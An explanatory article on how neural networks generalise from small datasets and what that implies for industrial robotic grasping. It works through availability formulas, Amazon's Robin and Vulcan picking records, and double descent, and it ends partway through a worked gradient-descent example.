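# How neural networks generalise from small datasets, and what this means for robotic grasping

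## What a grasping network learns, and why its data are scarce

Robotic grasping is the task of choosing where and how a robot's gripper should hold an object so that the arm can lift it securely. Factories and warehouses use it to empty bins of loose parts, pack orders and load machines. Early methods calculated grasps from the object's shape and the forces at the contact points. Researchers have since turned increasingly to neural networks, which learn from examples of successful and failed grasps. Networks tend to need many examples, and in a factory each one takes a person's or a robot's time. Grasping networks therefore often have to learn from small datasets and still generalise, meaning that they perform well on examples outside the training data.

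### Training, testing and the generalisation gap

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. For example, a robot might pick steel brackets out of a bin with a two-finger gripper, under a depth camera. A program proposes a grasp, and the network takes as input x, the patch of the depth image around that grasp. Its output, f(x; w), is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the grasp will hold, where w is the set of weights, often millions of them. Before training, the weights are random, so the output is meaningless.

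Training requires examples with known answers. Each example pairs an input with a label y: 1 if the gripper lifted the bracket, 0 if it missed or dropped it. A loss function ℓ measures how far an output lies from its label, and the training error is the average loss over the n examples:

training error = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

The usual way to reduce this error is gradient descent (Zhang, Lipton and colleagues, 2021, *Dive into Deep Learning*). For each weight, the procedure calculates whether the training error would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly, then shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers the error. It repeats this many times.

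The cell's operator cares about how well the gripper will pick brackets it has not yet tried. The generalisation error is the average loss over all the picks the cell could ever meet under the same conditions, and the generalisation gap is that error minus the training error. Nobody has all those picks, so engineers estimate the generalisation error from recorded picks that they keep out of training. With 1,000 recorded picks, they might train on 700, use 150 as a validation set and keep 150 as a test set. The validation set guides decisions such as how large a network to use and when to stop training. They use the test set only once, at the end, because making those decisions on it would fit the network to the test set and leave no independent check.

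A network overfits when it fits peculiarities of the training examples that do not hold for new ones. If most of the dropped brackets in the recordings happened to lie near a scratch on the bin floor, the network may learn to predict drops from the scratch. In *Suitability Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms*, Peric and Engler (2021) trained a network to tell apart four small wooden figures in depth images. After training on 500 images per figure, it correctly classified 99.17% of the training images but only 66.24% of the test images, which showed the same four figures. The task was recognition, not grasping, but a network that scores grasps can overfit in the same way. A low training error is therefore not evidence of good or bad generalisation, since large networks often fit their training data closely and still do well on new data, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

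All of this assumes that the new picks come from the same conditions as the recorded ones. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. If brackets start arriving from a new supplier with a shinier finish, the depth images change, but the rule for which grasps hold stays the same. When the finger pads wear down, the images look the same, but some grasps that used to hold now slip. Testing on old recordings can't reveal either change. Zhang and colleagues note that no method can learn to cope with the difference without some assumption about how the old and new conditions relate.

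Distribution shift is permanent in some plants. Shi, Wolf and Rayyes (2026), in *An Autonomous Adaptive Learning System for Robotic Grasping in the Circular Factory*, consider plants that take used products apart for reuse. Parts on an ordinary production line are uniform and match their drawings, but parts in these plants arrive worn, bent, half dismantled or mixed across product generations, and the drawings show only how they once looked.

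### What the network predicts

The bracket network scores a grasp that another program has proposed. Other networks propose the grasp themselves or locate the part. The choice of output determines which labels the engineers have to collect.

The simplest output that describes a whole grasp is the planar grasp rectangle, which uses five numbers to give a position in the image, an angle, a width and a height. Mehman Sefat, Ahmad and colleagues, in *Robotic Grasping in Agile Production*, also describe a variant that replaces the height with a depth value. The rectangle assumes a gripper that comes straight down, usually under an overhead camera. *MVB-Grasp* (2026) lists rectangle methods as having four degrees of freedom, while the survey *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025) gives them two or three. On either count, the gripper can approach only from directly above,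 so it may be unable to grasp a bracket that leans against the wall of the bin.

A 6-DoF grasp removes that limit by specifying the gripper's full pose, three coordinates of position and three of rotation, so the gripper can approach from any side. Mehman Sefat and colleagues caution that such poses are hard to predict directly and usually need refining afterwards. Contact-GraspNet simplifies the problem by treating each sampled point on the visible surface as a possible finger contact. The network then has to predict only the gripper's rotation and opening width at that point (Töper, Yelvande and colleagues, *Picking Bins Empty*, 2026).

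*Demonstrating Multi-Suction Item Picking at Scale via Multi-Modal Learning of Pick Success* (Wang, van Baar and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Amazon whose network, like the one in the bracket example, scores proposed picks. A separate program generates candidate picks across the visible items. For each candidate, the network receives colour, depth and segmentation images, along with the pick's position, the tool's orientation and which of the gripper's suction pistons will act. It returns a probability of success, so that the robot can attempt the more promising candidates. The team trained the network on about 275,000 executed picks, used 69,000 more to decide when to stop training, and tested it on a further 86,000.

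The last kind of output is the pose of a known part, meaning its position and orientation in the bin, rather than a grasp. Model-based picking uses this output. One network finds the bracket in the image, and a second estimates its pose using the CAD model, the digital drawing of the part. Software then looks up grasps that somebody has defined once in the bracket's own coordinates, moves them to the estimated pose, and discards those that would cause a collision or that the arm cannot reach. The pose and the chosen grasp together determine how the bracket sits between the robot's fingers, so the robot can also set it down in a required orientation.

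Model-free picking predicts grasps directly from sensor data without knowing the object, usually as rectangles, 6-DoF poses or pick scores. It needs no preparation for a new part, but it doesn't provide the information needed to place a part in a chosen orientation. Töper and colleagues judge it inferior to model-based picking when a bin holds a single known type of part. Model-based picking can fail because the detector misses a part, the estimated pose is slightly wrong, or every defined grasp is blocked. In Töper and colleagues' trials on automotive parts, the model-based system rarely dropped anything but left about half the parts in the bins, while the model-free system emptied every bin but had many failed attempts.

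The two approaches also require different kinds of generalisation. A pose network trained for one bracket must cope with new views, lighting and clutter, but the shape stays the same. A model-free network must also cope with new shapes, unless the plant only handles one part. Developers of pose estimators are now also trying to avoid training for each part. The system in *xperception* (2026) estimates the pose of a new part from its CAD model, using large pretrained vision networks and no annotated images of that part.

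### Where labels come from

People can supply the labels. In the study by Töper and colleagues, an experienced user needed 30 to 45 minutes to annotate the grasps for one part on a screen. Each part type needs annotating only once, not in every image, because grasps defined in the part's own coordinates apply wherever the part lies. A plant with 100 part types would still need 50 to 75 hours, not counting the adjustments that often follow when some of the grasps turn out to slip.

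The time spent labelling individual images adds up faster. People took an average of 61 seconds to outline one object for a standard image collection. *Self-Supervised Object-in-Gripper Segmentation from Robotic Motions* (2020) estimates that, at that rate, labelling 301 images of each of 15 household objects would take more than 76 hours. Labelling suction points requires expertise as well as labour, which is why, according to *SuctionNet-1Billion* (2021), some earlier suction datasets stayed small.

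A robot can also label its own attempts. An electric gripper measures how far its fingers have closed, and if they have closed too far, they are holding nothing. On a vacuum gripper, the pressure signal shows whether it is holding something. These labels need no annotator, but they can miss errors, as in Töper and colleagues' system, where the gripper reading could not distinguish one part from two entangled ones. Their main drawback is the robot time they take. Pinto and Gupta collected 50,000 attempts in 700 robot hours for *Supersizing Self-supervision* (2015), or about 50 seconds per label. *Improving Data Efficiency of Self-supervised Learning for Robotic Grasping* (2019) describes a later project that gathered 800,000 attempts on 14 robots. Few factories could collect data on a similar scale. Zhang and colleagues estimate that for many tasks deep networks overtake simple linear models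 only with many thousands of examples. At 50 seconds each, 10,000 attempts would keep one robot busy for nearly six days without a break.

A robot cell in production collects labels as it works, but Wang and colleagues stress that it can try only one or a few picks per scene. Each label covers only the grasp that the robot executed, so the outcomes of all other grasps in the same image remain unknown. The data also depend on the older program that chose the picks. When the Amazon team had a robot execute randomly chosen candidates instead, the recordings contained more items lying partly under others. Successes outnumbered failures by about 11 to 1, so 275,000 picks contain only some 23,000 failures. A plant cannot simply produce more failures, because each one uses up production time.

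Simulation can label each grasp with very little effort. Software takes the CAD model of an object and computes from geometry or simulated physics which grasps would hold. *GraspFactory* (Srinivas, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of more than 109 million simulated grasps, organised by object, for two models of gripper. The drawback is the sim-to-real gap, the loss in performance when a network trained in simulation is used on a real robot. Simulators are especially weak at contact, because friction, soft finger pads and parts that push against one another are hard to simulate.

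Shi and colleagues propose combining simulated grasps, human demonstrations and real attempts in one database. Simulation would supply quantity and coverage. Demonstrations would show how people adapt their grip to worn or damaged objects, once software has translated human hand poses into poses for a two-fingered gripper. Real attempts would contribute the contact effects that simulators miss. So far the proposal is a design, and the team has left measuring its performance to future work.

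### Counting objects and scenes instead of images

Peric and Engler recorded 10,000 depth images of each of the four wooden figures. The resulting 40,000 images are a large dataset for a network that must recognise those four figures, but a tiny one for a network that must handle wooden figures in general, because it contains only four of them and more views of a cube add almost nothing about a cone.

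Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview many people in a few villages, and they have a formula for it. If a dataset holds n images, with m images of each object, the number of independent images it is worth is roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where ρ says how alike the errors on images of the same object are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Suppose ρ is 0.1. Then the 40,000 images are worth about 40 independent ones. Doubling the number of images per figure leaves that number almost unchanged, whereas a fifth figure raises it to about 50. Strictly, the formula applies to estimating an average, such as an error rate over many kinds of part, and it is only a rough guide to the value of data for training.

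Published grasping datasets can have far more labels than distinct objects or picks. GraspNet-1Billion, a standard benchmark, has more than a billion grasp labels, but they come from 97,280 images of 190 scenes, which contain only 88 different objects. *Efficient Heatmap-Guided 6-Dof Grasp Detection in Cluttered Scenes* (2024) describes this as the dataset's limitation and adds that the objects have similar shapes. SuctionNet-1Billion adds 1.1 billion suction labels to the same images, and therefore the same objects. An Amazon team used 27,977 data points from 1,000 robot picks to train a network that refines package picks (*Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025)).

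The shortage of objects shows up in test results. GraspNet-1Billion groups its test scenes by whether their objects were seen in training, are similar to those seen, or are novel. With images from its Kinect camera, the network in *MMGNet* (2026) reaches an average precision (a grasp-quality score out of 100) of 50.72 over the whole test. On novel objects it scores 25.49, the best result among the methods compared. *MultiGraspNet* (2026) also finds novel objects harder than seen or similar ones.

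In experiments that vary the number of training objects, networks also handle unseen objects better after training on more of them. *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) trained networks on recordings of people using hand-held grippers for tasks such as picking up a bottle and pouring from it. Each network trained on 1 to 32 objects of a single category, such as bottles, and was then tested on eight objects it had never seen. Scores rose steadily with the number of training objects. With 8 bottles, a network trained on an eighth of the demonstrations did much worse than one trained on all of them, but with 32 bottles the difference nearly vanished. In *Simulation-Driven Imitation Learning for Biosignals-Free Shared-Autonomy Prosthetic Grasping* (2026), a simulated study of prosthetic hands, success on 100 unseen objects rose from 26.84% to 42.22% as the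 number of training objects increased from 10 to 100.

Training data need variety in rooms and lighting as well as in objects. *HubEgo-100K* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the number of training samples fixed while varying the number of locations from 3 to 104. Performance in unfamiliar homes generally improved with more locations. Zhang and colleagues describe a company that trained a roadside detector for cars on images from a game engine. The detector worked on other rendered images but failed in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture.

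What counts as an independent example depends on what will vary in use. The bracket cell will only ever handle one shape, so the useful variety is in how the brackets pile up, how the light falls and how the surface varies between deliveries. A thousand images of a single pile give only one example of how brackets pile up. In a warehouse that stocks new products every week, each product counts as one example. Thanner and Soukup, who work on industrial inspection at the Austrian Institute of Technology, warn in *Lessons in training neural nets* that a network will probably misjudge any variation in appearance that its training data lack. They add that large industrial image collections are seldom available.

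### Many part types, small batches

A plant that makes millions of the same part can spread the cost of data over all of them, or avoid needing the data. Mehman Sefat and colleagues describe high-volume assembly lines that use custom-built feeders to deliver every part in the same pose, so the robot repeats a fixed motion. In low-volume production, a new feeder for each part makes no sense, and the robot has to find the part with a camera. Low-volume plants therefore depend most on learned grasping, but each order gives them the least data to learn from.

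For every new part, somebody has to define its grasps or collect grasp attempts, and may have to retrain a detector. Smaller firms often lack the computers for training. Sometimes they also lack an accurate CAD model of the part, which rules out both model-based picking and simulation of that part. A network pretrained on household objects may not suit a company's own castings.

The size of a batch limits how much a cell can learn while working on it. In an order of 400 brackets, each successful pick removes one bracket from the bin, so the cell records 400 successes plus any failures. It gets the last of these labels as it finishes the order.

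## How many failed picks a production line can bear

When a pick fails, a factory loses the time until the robot is working again. In a thought experiment by Peric and Engler, a robot makes 400 picks an hour around the clock, 1% of them fail, and somebody needs five minutes to clear each failure. In 24 hours, 96 of the robot's 9,600 picks fail, and clearing them takes eight hours.

### From success rate to lost production

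Eight hours is an overestimate, because a robot that is waiting for repair makes no picks and so causes no new failures. A better calculation starts from a single attempt. At 400 picks an hour, an attempt takes t = 9 seconds. If the probability of failure is p = 0.01 and a repair takes T = 300 seconds, the average attempt brings pT = 3 seconds of repair with it. Each attempt therefore uses up 12 seconds of the day, of which the robot spends 9 picking:

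availability = t / (t + pT) = 9 / 12 = 75%

A 24-hour day has room for 7,200 attempts and 72 stops, with the stops taking six hours in total. The bracket cell would need an hour to pick an order of 400 brackets and about 20 minutes for repairs.

Peric and Engler compared their eight hours with the working time of a real packing robot, which the companies Knapp and Covariant had installed at an electronics wholesaler. It handled almost 78,000 kinds of small goods with an accuracy above 99%, yet its makers said it worked only 14 hours a day. Peric and Engler thought this realistic given their estimate. The corrected calculation leaves 18 working hours, so a 1% error rate would explain at most six of the ten hours a day when the robot was not working. Maintenance or the wholesaler's shifts may account for the rest.

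The table applies the formula to a robot that fails less often and to robots that recover from failures on their own. It includes an assumed 3 seconds for a robot to notice an empty gripper and return to the bin to try again. The failed attempt itself still takes 9 seconds, so the last column counts only successful picks.

| Who clears the failure | Failure rate p | Repair time T | Availability | Attempts per day | Successful picks per day |
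|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 1% | 300 s | 75% | 7,200 | 7,128 |
| A person | 0.1% | 300 s | 96.8% | 9,290 | 9,281 |
| The robot | 1% | 3 s | 99.7% | 9,568 | 9,472 |
| The robot | 10% | 3 s | 96.8% | 9,290 | 8,361 |

A robot that fails on 10% of its attempts and recovers by itself has the same availability as one that fails on 0.1% and waits for a person, because the average recovery time per attempt, pT, is 0.3 seconds in both cases. The self-recovering robot also delivers 17% more brackets a day than the robot that needs a person for 1% of its attempts.

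Most cells have several kinds of failure, and the formula then has a term for each: t / (t + p₁T₁ + p₂T₂ + …). Suppose 5% of attempts fail and one failure in twenty needs a person. Availability is then about 91%, and the failures that need a person cause 84% of the lost time. An engineer with a limited budget would do better to prevent these few long stops than to raise the overall success rate by a point.

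Rearranging the formula shows that, for a line to reach an availability A, the rate of failures that need a person must stay below t(1 − A) / (A·T). If each pick takes 9 seconds and each repair takes five minutes, an availability of 95% allows one stop in about 630 attempts, and 99% allows one in 3,300.

Faster robots need to be more reliable, since they miss more picks during a five-minute stop. If the bracket cell sped up from 400 to 600 picks an hour and 1% of picks still caused a stop, its availability would fall from 75% to 67%. The 50% increase in speed would add only a third more attempted picks per day.

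The average pace also doesn't show how a stop affects the next machine. Suppose a press takes one bracket every 12 seconds, which is the robot's average pace with 1% stops. The press uses 25 brackets during a five-minute repair, so the line needs a buffer of at least 25 between the two machines to keep the press running. The robot then needs 15 minutes to refill the buffer, because it gains only one bracket on the press every 36 seconds. Stops also come after about 15 minutes of picking on average, but at irregular intervals, so the next one will often come before the buffer is full and leave the press idle. With 0.1% stops, the robot picks for an average of two and a half hours between stops, and the same buffer nearly always has time to refill.

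These figures assume that somebody starts each repair at once. Ten cells with 72 stops a day each would need 60 hours of repair work a day, or two and a half people on duty around the clock. If the stops fell to 0.1%, one person on duty could in principle look after about 30 cells, though some repairs would have to wait.

### What counts as a failed pick

The formula needs a separate failure rate for each kind of failure, which published success rates seldom provide. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes three kinds of failure in Robin, Amazon's fleet of package-sorting robots. A Robin arm uses a tool with eight suction cups to lift packages one at a time from a pile on a conveyor belt. It sets each package on a small mobile robot, which carries it to its drop point.

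In a planning failure, the robot finds no pick it can safely attempt. Every possible pick may lead to a collision, or the packages may be out of reach. Sometimes a workable pick exists but the software never checks it, because checking arm movements takes time and it can check only a few candidates per scene. *Pick Planning Strategies for Large-Scale Package Manipulation* (Li, Keipour and colleagues, 2023) describes how this happens with Robin, whose software fits an ellipse into the visible face of a package and looks up a prepared set of suction positions for an ellipse of that size. The method is fast, but occasionally all the prepared positions fail the checks while a usable one lies elsewhere on the package.

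In a holding failure, the robot attempts the pick and then loses the package. The consequences depend on where the package lands. Amazon's *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* separates packages that stay on or fall back onto the belt, which the robot can pick again, from packages that fall outside it. Packages that fall outside the belt need a person to deal with them and may block the cell, be damaged or get lost.

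In a multi-pick failure, the robot lifts two or more packages at once. Nothing falls, and the pressure sensor may register a success, but a mobile robot may then carry two packages to one destination.

The grasp success rate, successful picks divided by attempted picks, is a poor measure of these failures. It omits planning failures, because the robot makes no attempt. A system can raise its rate by refusing every difficult pick and leaving those parts in the bin, as the model-based system in Töper and colleagues' trials did. The rate also gives a failure that takes 3 seconds to fix the same weight as one that takes 5 minutes.

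Amazon kept a more useful record for its stowing robot, which pushes items into crowded fabric shelves. For *Stow* (2025), human observers classified the outcomes of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse. They counted an attempt as an unproductive cycle if the item did not go in but stayed securely in the tool, so that the robot could put it back in the queue. They recorded damage to the item or its neighbours on the shelf separately. An unproductive cycle wastes a few seconds of the robot's time, whereas damage loses a product. A bracket cell could keep a similar log of how many picks the line requested, how many the robot attempted, and who had to clear each failure.

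### Robin's record

Robin has the best-documented learned picking system in production. By October 2023 the fleet was handling up to 6 million packages a day and had moved more than 2 billion. As in Wang and colleagues' system, a model scores the candidate picks, and the robot tries the highest-scoring one that passes the collision and reach checks. This way the robot picks easy packages first, which often uncovers the harder ones beneath them.

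The main training set held 394,872 picks from hundreds of cells, and 59,646 of those picks (about 15%) had failed. Failures are rarer in operation, at about 6% of the picks in the test data, so Li and colleagues deliberately included more of them in the training set.

Software computes features that engineers had reason to think important, such as the height of the package, how flat its surface is, how many suction cups will touch it, how well the tool lines up with the surface, and which neighbouring packages lie higher or lower. Gradient-boosted trees then use these features, rather than the images themselves, to predict whether a pick will succeed. This type of model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. The deployed version averages five such models. A deep network finds the packages in the camera image and identifies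 their material, so the trees only had to learn from the 394,872 picks how geometry and suction affect success.

Li and colleagues also tried models that learned directly from images, depth and pick data, and found no significant improvement. The trees ran faster, so the robot could score more candidates in the time available, and engineers could see which features led to a bad prediction. But Wang and colleagues later beat the shallow model with a pretrained deep network on Amazon's item-picking robots.

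Li and colleagues compared models by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random successful pick above a random failed one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Plain accuracy would have been misleading, because a model that predicted success every time would have been right on 94% of the test picks.

Training on recent data seemed to help on test picks near the centre of packages, where a model trained on about 230,000 older picks reached an AUC of 0.725 and one trained on 394,872 newer picks reached 0.755. The newer set was also 70% larger, so the difference could come from age, size or both. On test picks spread over the whole package, the older data did just as well, with an AUC of 0.807 against 0.802 for the newer data.

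Increasing the variety of the data had a clearer effect. Robin had always aimed for the centre of a package, so its records contained few picks elsewhere. When Li and colleagues replaced about 41,000 of the newer picks with the same number from all over the package, the AUC on the spread-out test rose from 0.802 to 0.848.

A sizeable portion of the failures came from causes that the features did not record, such as worn suction cups, so none of these models could predict them. Training on more picks with the same features would not have helped, but a maintenance check might have prevented these failures.

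Amazon tested six ways of choosing picks side by side on its working fleet, each on about 1.16 million picks. The best hand-written rule, which took packages from the top of the pile first and broke ties by height, succeeded on 92.28% of picks. Choosing by the model's predictions succeeded on 93.73%, a gain of 1.45 percentage points that removed 19% of the failures. If that gain carried over to a fleet moving 5 million packages a day, it would prevent about 72,000 failed picks daily. Li and colleagues suspect that the hand-written rule sent the robots to tall, unstable packages too early.

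Running the methods at the same time mattered. The team had previously compared success rates before and after each change. Li and colleagues warn that such comparisons are prone to bias and can't reliably identify the better method when success rates exceed 90% and the differences are small. Changes in the mix of packages or the state of the suction cups between the two periods may affect the success rate more than the change of method does.

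Robin's absolute success rate depends on the test. Li and colleagues report 98% for the deployed method over 200 million packages, 96.20% for the same method in a trial of about 90,000 picks, and 93.73% for the best method in the six-way comparison. A buyer who compared one supplier's production figure with another's trial result could choose the worse robot.

The bracket cell takes 9 seconds per pick and 5 minutes per repair. At those speeds, even the lowest of these failure rates, 6.27%, would leave the robot working only about a third of the time if every failure needed a person. Robin can tolerate such a rate because when a package stays on the belt, the robot only has to try again.

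### A 20% cut in failures, from 1,000 new picks

*Learning to Optimize Package Picking* describes a later improvement to Robin's method. The earlier model could only rank candidate picks that other software had proposed. The new one adjusts a candidate before the robot tries it, by rotating the tool and shifting it across the surface.

The team began with 1,000 executed picks and made slightly altered copies of each by moving or turning the tool at random. They used the existing success model to predict which version was more likely to work, then trained a new model on the changes that led from the worse version to the better one. In operation, the new model adjusts a pick in a few such steps. In one illustrated case, the predicted probability of success rose from 0.30 to 0.89 after two steps.

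The team tested the method on 2 million picks in test cells built to resemble Robin's, rather than in the live fleet. Missed picks fell from 2.23% to 1.80%, a reduction of 19%, which the team rounds to 20%. The robot found no feasible pick in about 4.5% of cases with both the old and new models. These planning failures were the most common type of failure, though a grasp success rate would leave them out. Multi-picks rose slightly, from 0.84% to 0.89%, possibly because a firmer grip also lifts the neighbouring package. If the three rates don't overlap, total failures fell from about 7.6% to 7.2%, a reduction of only 5%.

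### Vulcan's record

Robin takes whichever package is easiest. Vulcan Pick, another Amazon system, has to find a particular product for a customer's order in a fabric shelf compartment, which typically holds two to eight items behind elastic bands. One arm holds the bands aside while another pulls the item out with suction cups. *Vulcan Pick*, by Park, Kulick and colleagues, reports on a deployment that began in October 2024 and handled more than 12,000 orders in about six months.

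They analysed the requests of January to March 2025 in detail. The team often cites a success rate of about 91%, and about 19.4% of requests went to people after planning failures. The two percentages have different denominators, so they can't simply be combined:

| Stage | Requests |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the robot | 6,561 |
| Lost to system faults | 41 |
| No safe way found to open the bands | 24 |
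| Opening the bands failed | 93 |
| No safe pick found | 1,246 |
| Pick attempted | 5,157 |
| Item picked successfully | 4,690 |

The robot completed 4,690 of 6,561 requests, or 71.5%. It succeeded in 90.9% of its 5,157 attempts to pull an item out. The 24 and 1,246 planning failures made up 19.4% of all requests. Multiplying 90.9% by the remaining 80.6% gives 73.3%, which is too high because it leaves out system faults and failed band openings. Three quarters of the requests the robot did not complete failed before it tried to pull the item out.

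Even the 71.5% figure covers only selected requests. Before an order reaches the robot, software examines photographs of the compartment and sends the order to a person if the item looks hard to identify, blocked, or impossible to reach with suction. Before the team introduced this filter, planning failed on more than 60% of requests. The filter made the robot look far more capable without changing its abilities. It was also good engineering, because a person can pick a hard item immediately if the shelf goes to the right station first.

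A planning failure at Vulcan's station doesn't stop work for long. The robot releases the shelf, and the warehouse software gives the order to a person. However, a mobile robot then has to carry the whole shelf to another station, and Park and colleagues warn that the extra traffic could cause congestion. A calculation of the robot cell's availability would not include this congestion, because it would occur outside the cell.

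Of the picks Vulcan attempted and failed, about 65% were missed picks, mostly because the suction was weak or the item caught on the shelf. Another 26% were multi-picks, in which the item dragged a neighbour out with it. Damage was rare, with seven cases.

The robot also corrects some of its failures. A camera on the arm follows the item while the robot pulls, and if the suction slips or a neighbouring item starts to move, the robot stops and plans again. Without these corrections, Park and colleagues count 4,447 successes in the same 5,157 attempts, or 86%. The corrections saved 243 of the other 710 picks, with no new training data for those items. The winner of Amazon's 2017 picking competition succeeded on 72% of its grasps and took 30 seconds for each, though its task and objects were different.

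### How far these records carry over to a small factory

Few companies publish figures this detailed, and those for Robin and Vulcan come from Amazon's own researchers. Company announcements are weaker evidence. In October 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several robot arms, as one of Amazon's newest warehouse technologies. A February 2026 update to the article said that Amazon no longer used Blue Jay in its operations but was keeping the underlying technology.

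Picking remains a small part of warehouse robotics even at Amazon. The company has more than a million robots (Wilkins, 2026, *Amazon Has Now Deployed Over 1 Million Robots*). Most of them only move goods around. Scott Dresser, a vice-president of Amazon's robotics business, told Ars Technica in October 2026 that only a few thousand of the robots are arms that handle products or packages directly, according to a summary of the interview by the Chinese outlet 具身志 (2026, *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题*). Amazon expects to more than double its number of arms during 2026 and to use Vulcan more widely in 2027.

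A small factory cannot gather data as quickly as Amazon. At 5 million packages a day, Robin's fleet makes 394,872 picks in under two hours. The bracket cell, at 7,200 attempts a day, would need 55 days without a break to make as many. If 1% of its picks failed, it would record 72 failures a day and take more than two years to reach the 59,646 in Amazon's training set. As the cell improved, it would collect the failures that could improve it further more slowly, and at a 0.1% failure rate it would need more than 22 years to reach the same number.

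The bracket cell handles one shape, while Amazon's data had to cover every package that customers order, so the cell may need far fewer picks. Amazon's results don't show how many fewer. Li and colleagues describe their method as effective with smaller amounts of data, but they mean about 230,000 picks. The method that learned from 1,000 picks doesn't show that 1,000 are enough either, because every training example depended on a success model already trained on far more production picks. A factory that obtained such a model from its supplier might be able to adapt it with a few days of its own picks. Without one, the factory could only tell which altered picks were better by trying them all on the robot.

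## Why large networks can generalise from few examples, and when they do not

A network of 10 million weights trained on the bracket cell's 700 recorded picks has about 14,000 weights per pick. It can fit all 700 exactly, including any that the gripper sensor labelled wrongly. Experiments have shown that such a network may still generalise as well as a small one, or better, although textbooks long advised against networks with so many weights per example. This holds only under certain conditions, which a factory has to check.

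### The U-shaped error curve

The classical advice rests on splitting a model's error into parts. Imagine that the engineers train the same kind of model many times, each time on a fresh set of 700 picks, and then give every trained model the same new grasp. Bias is the distance between the models' average prediction and the right answer. Variance measures how widely their predictions scatter around that average. For squared error,

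expected error = bias² + variance + noise

where noise is the part that nobody could predict from the inputs, such as the effect of an oil film that a depth camera can't see.

A model that only compares a bracket's height with one threshold gives nearly the same answers whichever 700 picks it learns from, but many of those answers are wrong, so it has low variance and high bias. A model with many weights follows its 700 picks closely, including their random quirks, so a different 700 would produce a different model. It therefore has low bias but high variance. As the number of weights grows, bias falls, variance rises, and the error on new picks follows a U-shaped curve. The classical rule is to choose the size where that error is lowest.

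Learning theory turned this rule into a guarantee. In its usual form, given in *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021), the generalisation gap is at most about √(capacity / n), where capacity measures how flexibly the model can fit arbitrary labels and n is the number of training examples. For a neural network, capacity is at least roughly the number of weights. With 10 million weights and 700 picks, the bound comes to about 120, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. The network may still generalise well, but this bound can't guarantee it.

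Practice was already at odds with the theory in 1995, when the statistician Leo Breiman asked why heavily parameterised networks did not overfit. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and others showed that standard image networks can fit even randomly assigned labels, although the same networks generalise well when trained on correct labels.

Belkin describes a case that is even harder for the classical account to explain. If 80% of the labels in a two-class problem are replaced with coin flips, even the best possible predictor is wrong on 40% of new labels. Kernel machines, which predict from a new input's similarity to each training example, can fit all of these training labels and still have an error rate close to 40% on new ones. Their generalisation gap is about 40 percentage points, but no model could do much better, so a large gap does not prove that a model is bad.

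### Double descent, worked for 100 examples

A model interpolates when it fits every training example exactly. As a model grows towards the smallest size at which it can interpolate, its error on new examples often rises sharply. Beyond that size the error may fall again, and researchers call the whole pattern double descent.

*Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2019) gives an exact formula for a simple case. Each example has D features, which are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The right answer is a weighted sum of all D features plus random noise of variance σ². The modeller picks p of the features at random and fits their weights to n examples by minimising the squared error. If p is larger than n, many settings of the weights fit the examples exactly, and the modeller takes the one with the smallest sum of squared weights.

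Let S be the sum of the squared true weights on the features in the model, and U the same sum for the features left out. The expected squared error on a new example is then

(U + σ²) · (1 + p / (n − p − 1)) if p ≤ n − 2

S · (1 − n/p) + (U + σ²) · (1 + n / (p − n − 1)) if p ≥ n + 2

and it is infinite in between. The table works this out for n = 100 examples. It assumes D = 200 features, true weights whose squares sum to 1, noise of variance 0.04, and an average choice of features, so that S = p/200.

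| Parameters p | S | U + σ² | Multiplier on U + σ² | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 2.02 | 1.60 |
| 90 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 11 | 6.49 |
| 110 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 12.1 | 5.98 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.04 | 2.01 | 0.58 |

Always answering zero would give an error of 1.04, which is lower than the error of the first three models. Only the model with 200 parameters, twice the number of examples, is useful. It still misses half of the signal (S · (1 − 100/200) = 0.5), so it doesn't recover the true weights, but it no longer magnifies the noise elevenfold.

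The peak in test error occurs because, with about 100 parameters and 100 examples, essentially one setting of the weights fits the examples exactly, and reproducing their noise usually takes very large weights. With 200 parameters, many settings fit exactly, and some of them have small weights.

The second descent depends on the assumptions. If the noise variance were 1 instead of 0.04, the 200-parameter model would have an error of 2.51, worse than the 2.0 from always answering zero. The result also needs features that are individually weak and that nobody knows how to rank. When Belkin and colleagues added the most useful features first, the best model had fewer parameters than examples. Robin is closer to this case, because its engineers chose the features by hand. Adding a penalty on large weights to the loss can also avoid the peak. According to work that Belkin and colleagues cite,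 the double-descent shape disappears with the best penalty strength.

None of this is unique to neural networks. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) reproduces double descent with simple linear models and argues that decades-old theory can explain it.

### How training chooses among solutions that fit

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution among the many that fit the data. In the regression above, the modeller imposed it by requiring the smallest weights. Gradient descent can produce the same preference even when the modeller doesn't specify it.

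Suppose a model with two weights predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and is trained on a single example, x = (1, 2) with the answer y = 5. The weights (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit this example exactly, so the training error gives no basis for choosing between them. For a new input (2, 1), however, they predict 10, 7 and 4.

Gradient descent on the squared error starts here from (0, 0), with a step size of 0.05. The prediction is 0, which is 5 too low, so the gradient is 2 · (−5) · (1, 2) = (−10, −20). The first step moves the weights to (0.5, 1), where the prediction is 2.5, and the second moves them to (0.75, 1.5). Each step halves the remaining error. The weights approach (1, 2) in a straight line because every gradient is a multiple of the input. Of all the weights that fit, (1, 2) has the smallest sum of squares. Its sum is 5, compared with 10 for (3, 1) and 25 for (5, 0).

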